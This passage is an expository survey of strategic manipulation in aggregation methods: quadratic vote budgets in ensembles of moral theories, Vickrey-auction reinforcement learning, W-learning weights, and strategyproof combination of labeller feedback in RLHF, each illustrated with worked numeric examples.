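Splitting a theory into copies can also increase its influence when votes are limited by budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving each theory a budget in proportion to its credence, where a vote uses up the square of its size. In the classic trolley task, deontology with 40% can cast a vote of √0.4 = 0.63, and utilitarianism with 60% a vote of √0.6 = 0.77. If someone splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, their votes add up to 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and deontology wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. To avoid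 this, Ecoffet and Lehman give all theories equal budgets and multiply the votes by credence afterwards.

When a vote budget lasts a whole episode, a theory might also steer the agent into situations where its opponent has a lot at stake, so that the opponent spends its votes early. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but did not test for it.

### Auctions and learned weights

An ensemble can auction control instead of charging for votes. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) builds an agent from members that can each perform one action. In every state, the members bid for the right to act in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is the best strategy in a single Vickrey auction because a member's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

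The winning bidder collects the reward for its action and then sells the next state to whichever member wins there. If the action earns 1, the next state sells for 9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the right to act is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. When every member bids the Q-value of its action under optimal play afterwards, the highest bid identifies the optimal action.

If the members knew these Q-values, honest bidding would be best whatever the others did. In practice, a state's resale price depends on later bids, and Chang and colleagues prove only the weaker result that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium. They also give each member a clone with the same action, so that the top two bids match and the winner pays what it bid. This guards against bubbles, in which prices rise without any reward to justify them. A version that conserves credit in this way performed best of those they tested.

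All the money in this economy comes from one task reward, so the auction coordinates selfish members without having to reconcile different goals. In the three-member example, an auction for control selects R, the action with the lowest total. Control is worth 6 to member 3, and 5 to each of the others if member 3 would otherwise win, so member 3 wins, pays 5 and plays R. Members 1 and 2 together would have paid up to 10 to prevent this, but each bids alone. The VCG charge for R is 10 because it counts both of their losses.

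W-learning, which gives control to the member with the most to lose, doesn't let members choose their bids. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, initially considered letting every losing member raise its bid until it won. He rejected this because it would start an "arms race" in which all the bids grew without limit. Lowering the winner's bid would not help either, because control would then keep passing between members forever.

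His solution was to make the weight measure a loss. When the ensemble takes another member's action, leading to reward r and state s′, the losing member updates its weight W by

new W(s) = (1 − α) × old W(s) + α × ( Q(s, a) − ( r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′ ) )

where a is the action it wanted. The weight moves towards the difference between what the member expected from its own action and what it got, so it can't exceed the gap between the member's highest and lowest possible Q-values. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, describes the method as a "fair" way to resolve the competition.

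As with variance voting, whoever writes the rewards, rather than the member itself, can exaggerate. Humphrys proves that multiplying a member's rewards by a constant multiplies its weights by the same constant. If a member has only two possible rewards, its strength depends on the difference between them. A member with rewards of 8 and 5 is stronger than one with 2 and 0, which is stronger than one with 10 and 9. He treats this scaling as a useful way for a designer to balance the members of one agent. If rival designers supplied the members, each would have a reason to scale up its own member's rewards.

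### Strategic feedback in preference training

People can also exaggerate when their judgements train a shared model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward for each labeller and then combine the estimates.

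One of their examples has two labellers and two features. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, the method selects A, which has a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as labeller 2 likes it, their opinions of that feature cancel and the method selects B. Labeller 1's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the total falls by a quarter. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can destroy nearly all the value of the trained model.

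Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k labellers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average value. This is because a strategy-proof method in their general setting must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed responses, so it can miss a response that suits nearly everyone.

They propose a compromise that takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences on each feature, then picks the policy with the best result under cautious assumptions about estimation error. If policies can adjust every feature independently, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, but only if the median preference approaches the mean. The median would serve a population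 badly if a small minority cared intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposed. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, which limits a group's gain from manipulation according to its share of the population.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without estimating individual rewards. Labellers can report only which response is better, not by how much. If they answer without random error and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, the trained model has the same average effect as following a randomly drawn labeller on each question, so honest feedback is the best strategy. This depends on the model answering at random in the learned proportions, since always giving the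 most popular response would be a different rule.

In the worst case, where a few people care intensely and a large majority leans mildly the other way, random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. It was limited in all four cases because this pattern did not arise. The calculations use preferences fitted to people's actual choices and involve no attempt at manipulation, so they measure only the welfare lost by using random dictatorship to protect against exaggeration. How often labellers exaggerate in practice remains an open question.
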